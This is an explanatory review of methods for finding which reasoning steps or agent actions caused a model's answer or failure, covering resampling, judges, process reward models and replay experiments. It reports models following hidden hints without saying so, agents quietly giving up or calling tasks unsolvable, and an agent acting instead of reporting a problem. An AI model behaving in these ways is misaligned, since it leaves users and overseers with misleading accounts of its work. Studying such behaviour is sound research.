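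Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is near 50%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.1, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Du and colleagues reduced this noise by looking for stretches of the trace where the probability stays level and pooling the continuations within each. They called a step consequential if the probability jumped there by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence, and they could attribute the jump to that one step.

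To check these labels, they split the continuations into two halves. Of the steps they identified from one half, 97% to 99% met the same standard in the other. When they instead compared neighbouring steps one pair at a time, only 10% to 36% of the selected steps did.

The threshold also misses influence that builds up over many small steps. Ten steps that each raise the probability by 0.05 would together raise it by 0.5, yet none would count as consequential. Influence does sometimes build up this way. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and had the model continue them with the hint removed. The hinted answer's probability usually rose gradually over many sentences. Du and colleagues ran only one model in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. That model reached 59% of its wrong answers through a gradual rise in probability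 and 24% through a sudden one.

### Two similar self-checks

In one of Du and colleagues' traces, a model works on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, it writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but this has no effect on the probability of its final answer, which is correct. At step 305, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. It then finds a wrong sign, and the probability of the final answer rises from about 52% to about 94%.

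Du and colleagues write that the two steps look equally important from the text alone. That seems a little too strong, because the later step names a particular coordinate, and a reader who worked out where point A belongs would see that the suspicion was right. But even that reader wouldn't know what the model would have done without the step. Before the step, the model already had about an even chance of reaching the answer. If it had been almost certain to notice the sign a few lines later anyway, the same sentence would have had almost no advantage.

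A single trace limits how well even a careful reader can judge a step's advantage, because advantage depends on the model's other possible continuations and the trace shows only one. Two models could write the same mug solution word for word, even if one always corrects its multiplication slips and the other rarely does. Step 4 could then be unimportant for the first model and decisive for the second. Information about the model's habits could help a judge do better, but it would have to come from other runs.

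### How well judges and trained critics do

Du and colleagues collected ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems from each of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. They had four judges, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, rate the advantage of each step from −1 to 1. Each judge saw the problem, the correct answer, the full solution and the step in question. The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, in which only about 2% of steps were consequential.

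Consequential steps are so rare that a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by the size of the judge's ratings and measured precision (the share of selected steps that are consequential) and recall (the share of consequential steps that are selected).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are consequential. If the judge's top 10 steps include 4 of them, precision is 40% and recall is 20%. If its top 100 include 10, precision falls to 10% and recall rises to 50%. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the judge ranked the steps. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.02, the share of consequential steps.

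The labels come from a limited number of continuations, so some labels are wrong and even a perfect judge could not score 1 here. To estimate a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues measured advantages from half of the continuations and scored them against labels based on the other half. This noise ceiling was about 0.6.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored 0.021, which is about chance. The wording of the task also mattered, since all four judges performed at chance when they had to estimate the probability after each step and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the next.

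Du and colleagues also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, to predict the measured probabilities from the text. The table shows how the critics did on new solutions from the datasets used in training.

| | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
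| Consequential steps among the top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for the top 0.5% | about 61% | 72% |

If a developer inspected only the few steps that a critic ranks highest, more than half would be consequential in a failed solution, but most would not be in a successful one.

The critics may do better on failed solutions partly because of an easy clue. In those solutions, steps that state a final answer were most often consequential, apparently because the model tended to produce a wrong answer abruptly at the end. A critic could score well by flagging these steps without understanding what went wrong earlier. Comparing the critics with a rule that always flags steps that state a final answer would show how much better they do than this shortcut.

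Du and colleagues conclude that a step's importance can be judged only partly from its text, because larger critics did hardly better than small ones. But the training data came from only 150 problems, so more data might help. The unaided judges did improve with size, and none was close to the strongest models of 2026. A judge that could easily solve the geometry problem would have a better chance of recognising the step that fixed it.

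The evidence is also limited to two small generators, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, which gave similar results. Only the 1.7B model was tested in thinking mode, where consequential steps were even rarer, at about 0.5%, and the critics were further below their ceiling. A frontier model might have fewer consequential steps on the same problems, because it would solve most of them whatever it wrote first, but it might have more on problems at the edge of its ability.

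### Steps that are necessary but have no advantage

A step can be essential to an argument and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out whether a logical expression is true. If the model is good enough to reach the right answer from any point in the trace, its probability of doing so is close to 1 throughout, so no step can raise it. Yet a wrong value for one part of the expression could have led to a wrong answer.

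The difference lies in what the step is compared with. Advantage compares it with whatever the model usually writes at that point, which often includes the step itself. Necessity compares it only with the alternatives. If the model writes step *a* with probability π, and *Q*′ is the average probability of reaching the answer after any other step, then

*V*(*s*) = π*Q*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − π)*Q*′

Subtracting this from *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives

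*A*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − π)(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*′)

Suppose a model writes "14 × 12 = 168" in 98% of runs. It reaches the right answer in 95% of those runs, but in only 15% of the runs where it writes something else. The step makes a difference of 0.80 compared with the alternatives, but its advantage is only 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, which makes it unimportant by the 0.1 threshold.

Du and colleagues accept this consequence because the step adds no information about where the model is heading. Advantage is therefore a sensible measure for finding turning points, but it is a poor guide to which steps a model could do without. Necessity is also hard to measure by resampling when a model nearly always writes the same thing, because few alternatives turn up for comparison.

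Researchers can instead replace a step and check whether the final answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had models follow chains of two to six facts about made-up words and state each intermediate result. The researchers then replaced one result with another that led to a known final answer. When they edited the text, Qwen3-4B changed its final answer to the predicted one in 88% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations for that result, it did so in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they inserted the same activations at a random position.

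The model had solved 224 of the 250 problems in the required format, so on average the steps had little room to raise its chance of success. Most steps would probably have had almost no advantage, even though the model clearly used their content. The tasks were simple lookups, and a smaller model relied on its steps much less as the chains grew longer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could support the answer by itself. The second test matters for a correct self-check, because corrupting the check might change nothing if the model had already calculated the answer properly. If the earlier result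 is wrong and the model follows the check to the right answer, it must be using the check.

By this measure, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, wrote on competition mathematics problems had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call such steps, which include some self-checks, decorative. However, they measured confidence by asking for an immediate answer, the approach that missed sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem, so they may have counted some plans as decorative when their effects come later. Still, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of another large model's accuracy, which suggests that many steps were unnecessary.

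The distinction also affects how to read Du and colleagues' conclusion that thinking mode leaves more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". They infer this from the share of solutions where success was likely from the first step, which rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode. But each continuation includes all the reasoning the model has yet to write, so a high probability at the start means that the model will reliably solve the problem, possibly through a long calculation that it needs every time. Asking the model for an immediate answer would help show whether it had already solved the problem.

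### When a cue settles the answer

Du and colleagues combined their measure with a hint test. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, whether the writer of each of 100 online posts was in the wrong. A clear majority of readers had judged that each writer had behaved badly. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share of answers in the writer's favour rose from 37% to 95%.

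At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. In one pair of responses, the model weighs up the same post at length with and without the cue. Its reasoning shifts the probability of its final answer when the cue is absent, but when the cue is present, that probability is close to 1 from the start.

In the response with the cue, the model eventually cites the expert's opinion as its reason for choosing B. This is the most useful sentence in the trace for a developer looking for outside influence, but its advantage is close to zero because the cue in the prompt had already made the answer nearly certain. A search for consequential steps would miss it, so such a search can't replace reading the trace for information like this.

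### Can people pick out the steps that mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees excerpts from traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems. Each excerpt had one sentence marked as the target, and participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, make the model write a different sentence in its place. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time.

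To find the right answers, the researchers deleted each earlier sentence in turn and made the model write the target sentence again. They removed all randomness from the model's output, so any change came from the deletion. A language model then judged whether the new sentence meant the same as the old one.

In one of the questions, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the number and length of the sprints, but the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model begins a different sentence about what to find first.

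A reader who chose the restatement had identified where the 60 metres came from in the trace. Deleting the restatement didn't change the target, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem. Deleting the filler changed what the model wrote next, but the filler still isn't a reason to believe that each sprint is 60 metres. In another question, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" removed the model's later question about whether its result was right. Losing that question could matter if the result were wrong, but here the result was correct.

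The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how a deletion will change the next sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Both models solved all the problems used, and the study didn't test whether the deletions affected the answers. Because randomness was removed, a deletion could also count as a cause even if it only slightly favoured one wording over another. Generating many continuations with and without the sentence would separate such small shifts from large ones.

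People answered 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek R1 correctly but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. They may have consistently chosen sentences with relevant content, while the right answers for Qwen3 were more often sentences without any.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) found a similar mismatch with a different method. It removed the content of individual steps from a model's parameters and checked how the model's prediction changed. People did not find the steps with the largest effects plausible as explanations.

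### What follows for process reward models

These results apply directly to process reward models, which have to predict from the text how good a step is. Human labels are expensive, so developers often train these models on utility labels estimated from continuations, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes.

Such labels can be very noisy. Du and colleagues point out that one well-known method used only eight continuations per step. When the probability of success is near 50%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so many apparent improvements would be due to chance. The method also used a different model to complete the solutions. A stronger model might recover from an error that the original model could not, and the label would then reflect the stronger model's ability instead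 of the original's.

More continuations would reduce the noise, but the labels would still measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from continuations, a judge and people. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error, continuation labels gave the worst results despite having the largest dataset, and human labels gave the best results with the least data.

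Even accurate labels may be hard to learn from the text. When Du and colleagues used the probability of a correct answer, which is closer to what process reward models predict, their critics scored 0.028 to 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60. A reward model that can't recognise turning points could credit the wrong steps during training.

Process reward models can still be useful. *StepWiser* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that a model trained on step labels can choose the best of several solutions much better than one trained only on final answers. Choosing between solutions requires a good overall ranking, which a model might achieve without locating the rare steps that changed the outcome. A developer who uses a process reward model for selection can test it by the accuracy of the solutions it selects. That accuracy is little evidence of whether the lowest-scoring step is where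 a solution went wrong, or whether that step changed the answer. Testing the first requires solutions with known errors, and testing the second requires continuations from the model that wrote the step.

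## Is the step blamed for an agent's failure the one that caused it?

When an agent fails a long task, developers want to know which step to fix. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips a company's policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 could have prevented the failure.

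Researchers usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed. In this example that would be step 5, if the agent would have applied the policy correctly after reading it. Reading the original run alone can't confirm this, because the definition depends on what would have happened after the correction. Agents also behave differently between attempts, so a correction usually makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

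### Causes guessed from finished transcripts

Many methods adopt this definition and then have a judge guess from the transcript which step meets it. The best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains failed runs by teams of agents. Several annotators read each log, named the agent and step responsible, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A judge reads the same log and scores a point if it names the same step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first judges named the same step 25.5% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

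Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *RAFFLES*, raised accuracy to over 50% on the algorithm-generated part and over 20% on the hand-crafted part. In their method, a central judge proposes a fault and other evaluators criticise the proposal and the reasons for it, over several rounds. The evaluators still have only the log, and nobody corrects the step and reruns the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same omission in the AgentLocate method. The AgentLocate paper defines the decisive step by what a correction would do, but states that its judge "does not execute" the correction.

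Other projects sort failures into categories instead of naming a step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs for HORIZON by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, robot and database tasks, whose length they increased in a controlled way. A judge assigned the failures to seven categories, such as planning errors and forgetting a constraint. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. They conclude that agents need better planning and memory, and that larger base models alone won't be enough. On 40 runs, the judge agreed with human labels (kappa 0.84) more than the human annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.61).

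The researchers controlled task length, so they have good evidence about how it affects success, but weaker evidence about why agents fail. A longer run gives an agent more chances to forget something, so a judge would find more forgetting in long runs even if forgetting rarely changed the outcome. The high kappa doesn't show whether forgetting caused the failures, because the human annotators couldn't test causes either.

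Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that in MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 failure modes drawn from 150 runs, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Finding one in a failed run is therefore weak evidence of what caused the failure. The MAST researchers also tried changes to the agents' design, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. Those experiments support the design changes, but they don't test whether any particular run was labeled correctly.

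### Labels with several defensible answers

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reread 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the official label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with a new plan and its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

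GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, so a low score on this benchmark can result from doubtful labels as well as a poor judge. However, Ma and colleagues began to doubt the labels when they compared them with models' answers, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that the models didn't match.

The labelling convention can matter even more than the annotators' care. Naagarajan and Streif studied runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Im's study. In most of the failures, the agent did nothing harmful but stopped early and handed the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run. Always choosing the last step therefore matched their label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs by Llama models. On those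 sets, this did better than every method they tested, including GPT-4o, which tended to name an earlier cause.

This result holds only where most failures are of this kind, but Canale and Soulis cite it as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, naming the last step is right 12% of the time. On the algorithm-generated part, the best positional rule is to name the first step, which is right 16% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of over 50% on that part, which such a simple rule can't produce.

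Much of the judges' poor performance on τ-bench came from using a different definition of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told the open model Mistral-Small-24B that the step where the agent gives up counts as decisive, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. They recommend that researchers subtract the accuracy of the best positional rule, such as always naming the first step, from a method's accuracy. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, a GPT-4o judge scored 30%, 14 percentage points better than that first-step rule.

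They also checked whether the failed τ-bench runs had a point of no return. After each change the agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a change that made this impossible. That change tended to fall in the middle of the run, and rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance at finding it.

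A point of no return is a stricter standard than the usual definition of a decisive step. An agent that gives up halfway hasn't made success impossible, and it might well succeed if made to continue. The 11.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other failures had no cause. The share also depends heavily on the task. With the same Llama model, it was 36.4% for airline customers and 2.3% for shop customers.

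### Testing a suspected step by replay

Replay turns the definition of a decisive step into an experiment:

1. Software records the run, along with everything needed to restore the environment to its state before each step.
2. A person or a judge picks a step and proposes a change to it.
3. The software restores the state before that step and makes the change.
4. The same agent continues to the end, making its own decisions.
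5. The experimenter repeats this several times, then does the same with the original step left unchanged.

If the run succeeds much more often with the change, the change helped. This works like resampling a written trace, except that the experimenter has to restore databases, files and web pages as well as text.

Researchers use replay in different ways:

| | DoVer | Causal Agent Replay | Who&When Pro |
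|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A failed run | A failed run | A successful run |
| Change at the chosen step | A corrected plan or instruction | The agent decides again, without help | An injected error |
| Outcome of interest | The run now succeeds | The failure becomes less likely | The run now fails |
| Product | A tested repair | The last step at which deciding again helps | Failed runs with a known error, for testing judges |

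DoVer splits a failed run into parts wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, GPT-4o names a suspect step and writes a repair, which the software tries three times. Ma and colleagues tested 171 suspect steps on the Who&When tasks. In 16% of cases, at least two of the three attempts succeeded. In 18%, the agents carried out the repair but made little progress, which Ma and colleagues count as refuting the diagnosis. In one of these cases, the repair told an agent to open a file it had already opened.

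Most of the other tests (61% of the total) were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the repair. In one, the repair was to jump to the end of an article, but the browsing agent could scroll only one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for jumping to the end and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the failures whose tests had been inconclusive.

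A failed repair is only modest evidence that the blamed step didn't cause the failure, because GPT-4o may have named the right step but proposed the wrong correction. A successful repair is also ambiguous, since DoVer's success rates include any runs that would have succeeded on a second try without help. Ma and colleagues had the system criticise and revise its work at the end of 26 failed runs, which rescued none of them, but this doesn't show what would happen if the agents simply restarted from the middle.

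*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without needing a corrected version of it. The method restores the state before the step, has the agent decide again, and measures how often the failure recurs. However, the agent also makes all its later decisions again. Suppose an agent makes a fatal choice at step 6 in half of its runs. Replaying a failed run from step 2 gives the agent another chance at step 6, so the failure rate falls to about 50% even if step 2 is irrelevant.

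Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still clearly reduces failures. This is almost the opposite of looking for the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. In the refund example, this could mean blaming step 40 if the agent sometimes entered the right amount on a second attempt.

Redoing a step also can't expose a mistake the agent always makes. An agent that skips the policy in every run will skip it again, so step 5 will seem to have no effect, even if reading the policy would have prevented the failure. The advantage of a written step has the same weakness. Shah's software can also force a different action, which avoids the problem, but someone has to propose that action.

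Sometimes a run fails only because two steps both go wrong. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, the published figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. Redoing one step of a failed run while keeping the other lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7, so the drops for the two steps add up to 1.4. But redoing both steps lowers the chance only to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Adding the separate effects therefore counts some of the blame twice.

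The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be redone. Here, a step lowers the chance of failure by 0.7 if it is redone first and by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is redone second. Each step's share is the average, 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. This confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah has validated the method only on artificial models.

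The **Who&When Pro** benchmark works in the opposite direction. Its researchers start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step and inject an error there (*Who&When Pro*, 2026). They keep the run only if it then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the researchers know what went wrong because they injected the error.

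The benchmark may be a poor test of diagnosis even though the cause of each failure is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of its runs by an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the injected error in every run, even though a reader would need the earlier steps to recognise some of the errors, such as the agent declaring a book ready to be placed when it hadn't found it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the errors.

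Injecting the errors had also changed the format of the runs. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when later steps also contained reasoning. The untrained judges tested in the same way lost at most 9 points, so their scores, though lower, were better evidence that they could diagnose errors.

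The better method can also differ between injected and natural failures. On the AFTraj benchmark, a classifier that read only the current turn found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall, but only because of the benchmark's particular mix of injected and natural failures. Every failure in the coding tasks was injected, so the two groups also differed in task type, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of injection.

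### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

Canale and Soulis use replay to grade the judges themselves. The judge reads a failed run, knows that it failed but not why, and returns a short diagnosis, a step number and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and executes the new action, and the original agent then continues by itself. To get a baseline, the software also replays the agent's original action at the same step. Each version runs five times, and the score, called causal repair, is the difference in success rates:

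causal repair = (successes after the new action ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the new action and in one of five after the original, causal repair is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the judge would also get credit for successes that were likely to happen anyway.

The runs take place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle compensation for late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A program checks the result exactly, including refunds to the cent. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from an early point. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

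In one of them, the agent's only failing was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The 13 judges proposed these repairs:

| Step | New action | Judges | Successes after new action | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
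| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Two very different repairs scored +60, so a benchmark that accepted only one step would have marked one of them wrong. The last row shows why the baseline has to restart at the same step as the repair. Three of five runs restarted at step 42 succeeded without a repair, but none succeeded with the judge's new refund. The score for a single failure is imprecise. If the true success rates were 80% and 20%, a score based on five runs each would have a standard error of about 25 points.

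Grok 4.7 had the highest average score over the 62 failures, +51.3 points (95% interval, +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of judges remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order isn't a reliable ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would rank fourth. Five of the failures were not repaired by any judge.

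Canale and Soulis selected failed runs that seldom recovered from an early restart, yet restarting at a random step with the original action still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without such a baseline, researchers could mistake many lucky second attempts for good diagnoses.

Always blaming the last step worked less well than letting the judge choose a step. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to change the final step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Agreement with other judges only partly predicted how well a judge did on causal repair. Canale and Soulis ranked the judges by how often each chose the step that the others chose most, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking by causal repair. Consensus was still useful, because repairs at the most popular step averaged +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 at other steps.

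Four of the judges also had to intervene during the same runs, without knowing that the runs would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse this way, at +30.6 points, while the other three showed no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early to make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. Identifying useful missing information is therefore not always enough to repair a run.

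These results come from one simulated workplace and small worker models. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found only three repeated failures in 210 first attempts, and all three usually disappeared on replay. The scores may not hold for the rarer and less predictable failures of stronger agents.

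Causal repair also depends only on the step and the action, so it doesn't test the judge's written diagnosis. A judge could send the right email at step 43 and still give a false reason for the original mistake. A developer who used the explanations to build a table of failure types would have to validate the types separately.

### Does the replay reproduce the original run?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should test the claim by replay, or use a method that replay has shown to be accurate. In a replay, the experimenter freezes the state of the environment, changes only the part of the history in question, and lets the agent continue. The change might correct an error, or keep the same words but attribute them to the user instead of the agent. In an experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage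 points more often when it was moved from their own reasoning to another source.

Correcting an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has issued the wrong refund, deleting the record of the refund from its history leaves the money with the customer. The experiment then measures how that record affects the agent. To measure the effect of the refund itself, the experiment has to start from before the refund was issued.

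Both experiments depend on accurate restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say existing replay methods assume this accuracy without measuring it. They tested it in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and continued each run with a fixed program instead of a model. Although the snapshots were identical, the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

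The cause was the random number generator. A computer usually takes its random numbers from a sequence fixed by a starting value. The live run had already used part of that sequence, but the snapshots did not record how much, so the restored runs began at the wrong place and their tools failed at different times than in the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 matched the live run.

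Before this fix, five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases, and only a comparison with the live run exposed the fault. Comparing the copies alone would have suggested that the restoration was perfect, much as a judge can look accurate because it gives the same answer twice.

The practical effect of such faults is less clear. The program retried failed tool calls, and its final result received the same grade as the live run's in every case. Different random draws should average out when an experimenter compares many continuations with and without a change. They matter more when the experimenter compares one restored run directly with the original.

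Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replay on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They reran the code the agent had written and required the printed output, database changes and test results to match those of the original run. With the declared settings, 42 runs met this standard. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised the number to 68.

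Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. When Liu and Lu ignored printed text, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four. But they also found a case where both reconstructions passed every check but had different login credentials. When a test program logged out of one session and then tried to add a playlist, this worked in one reconstruction and failed in the other. A replay can therefore match everything the experimenter checked and still behave differently later.

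### What a successful repair leaves open

A repair can work at a step where nothing originally went wrong. Suppose the refund agent issues the correct amount at step 40 because a judge supplied it. This customer gets the right refund, but the agent will probably skip the policy again on later runs. Step 40 is a good answer for someone who has to save the current run, but step 5 is probably better for someone who wants to prevent similar failures. Causal repair may not distinguish between the two steps. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and suggest combining their score with labels for the original cause.

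Many real runs can't be replayed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles. An agent that has emailed a customer can't unsend the email, and a website may have changed since the agent visited it. Even in a controlled setting, ordinary logs may not contain enough information to replay a run. The published Who&When logs contain only the agents' messages, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failed runs that they could restore.

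Reading transcripts is still useful for choosing what to test. The judges in ReplayRCA chose their repairs this way, and the best of them improved the success rate by about 50 points. A judge also proposed every suspect step in DoVer. Testing several possible corrections at each step of a 66-step run would require hundreds of replays, whereas a judge can narrow the search to a few.

If the run can't be restored, a developer can still test a diagnosis on new tasks. For example, to check whether skipping the policy causes wrong refunds, the developer could require the agent to read the policy before every refund on a random half of new tasks, using a simulation if mistakes would be costly. A higher success rate in that half would be evidence that the requirement helps prevent this kind of failure, though it wouldn't establish what caused the original one.

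## How should a study that relies on judges be designed and reported?

Anyone who analyses traces with a judge has to choose a judge model, a prompt, a way of dividing traces into steps and a set of statistics. Three judges, three prompts, two ways of dividing traces and two rules for repaired errors allow 36 analyses of the same traces. In *Transect*, a paper on software for analysing long agent runs, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that each choice can seem defensible while the result is impossible to reproduce. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. It can happen without dishonesty, because an analyst will probably look for a fault in the prompt after a surprising result but may not after an expected one.

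The steps below limit this freedom. They draw mainly on the guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues and on the principles that Kirgis and colleagues propose for evaluating agents.

### State the claim

The claim a study makes determines which of the judge's errors matter. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that might delete a database. If the question is whether this ever happened, the analyst can check every flag by hand, so false alarms do little harm, but a missed case could be serious. To claim that some behaviour makes failure more likely, the analyst needs to control both kinds of error.

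Analysts often need to read some traces before they know what to claim, but they should then test the claim on other traces. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, did this with a score for telling right answers to database questions from wrong ones. After exploring one benchmark, they fixed a revised scoring rule and four hypotheses before generating any answers for a second. On the second benchmark, the revised rule ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the original score and 74.9% for a simpler rule. Because they had fixed the plan in advance, they couldn't present the simpler rule as their prediction.

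Researchers can also state in the plan how they will interpret each possible result, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) did. Its plan was in a private repository, which is weaker evidence than a public registration because outsiders can't check the date.

### Define what counts and what doesn't

Each category needs a definition, an example that fits and a similar example that doesn't. Step 5 of the mug solution fits "misreads a condition". A solution that states both prices correctly but later forgets one doesn't fit, even though it reaches the same wrong answer.

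Dubois and colleagues first defined indirect refusal as avoiding a task without openly refusing it. They had to revise the definition to include giving up and claiming that the challenge was unsolvable, because some agents did this. The new definition is easier to apply, but it also covers agents that believed the task was impossible. A developer who used the resulting count to measure unwillingness would overestimate how often agents were unwilling.

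The guide also suggests including an "other" category and asking the judge to cite the passage behind each label. Pilditch and colleagues add that judges who must choose among unsuitable categories can be consistently wrong. Allowing only one label per step can also hide behaviour. In a research agent's run, their judge labelled only 2 of 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed others in outputs that the judge labelled as something else.

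### Read successful runs as well as failures

In an invented example, an agent completes 150 of 200 tasks, and a judge flags runs in which the agent acted without rereading the company's policy.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 60 | 25% |

The behaviour occurs in 60% of the failures and 60% of the successes, so the agent fails equally often with and without it. An analyst who read only the failures would miss this and might blame the behaviour for most of the agent's problems. If only 30 of the successful runs had shown the behaviour, the agent would have failed in 50% of runs with it and 14% of runs without it. That difference would be a reason to investigate further, though difficult tasks might cause both the behaviour and the failures.

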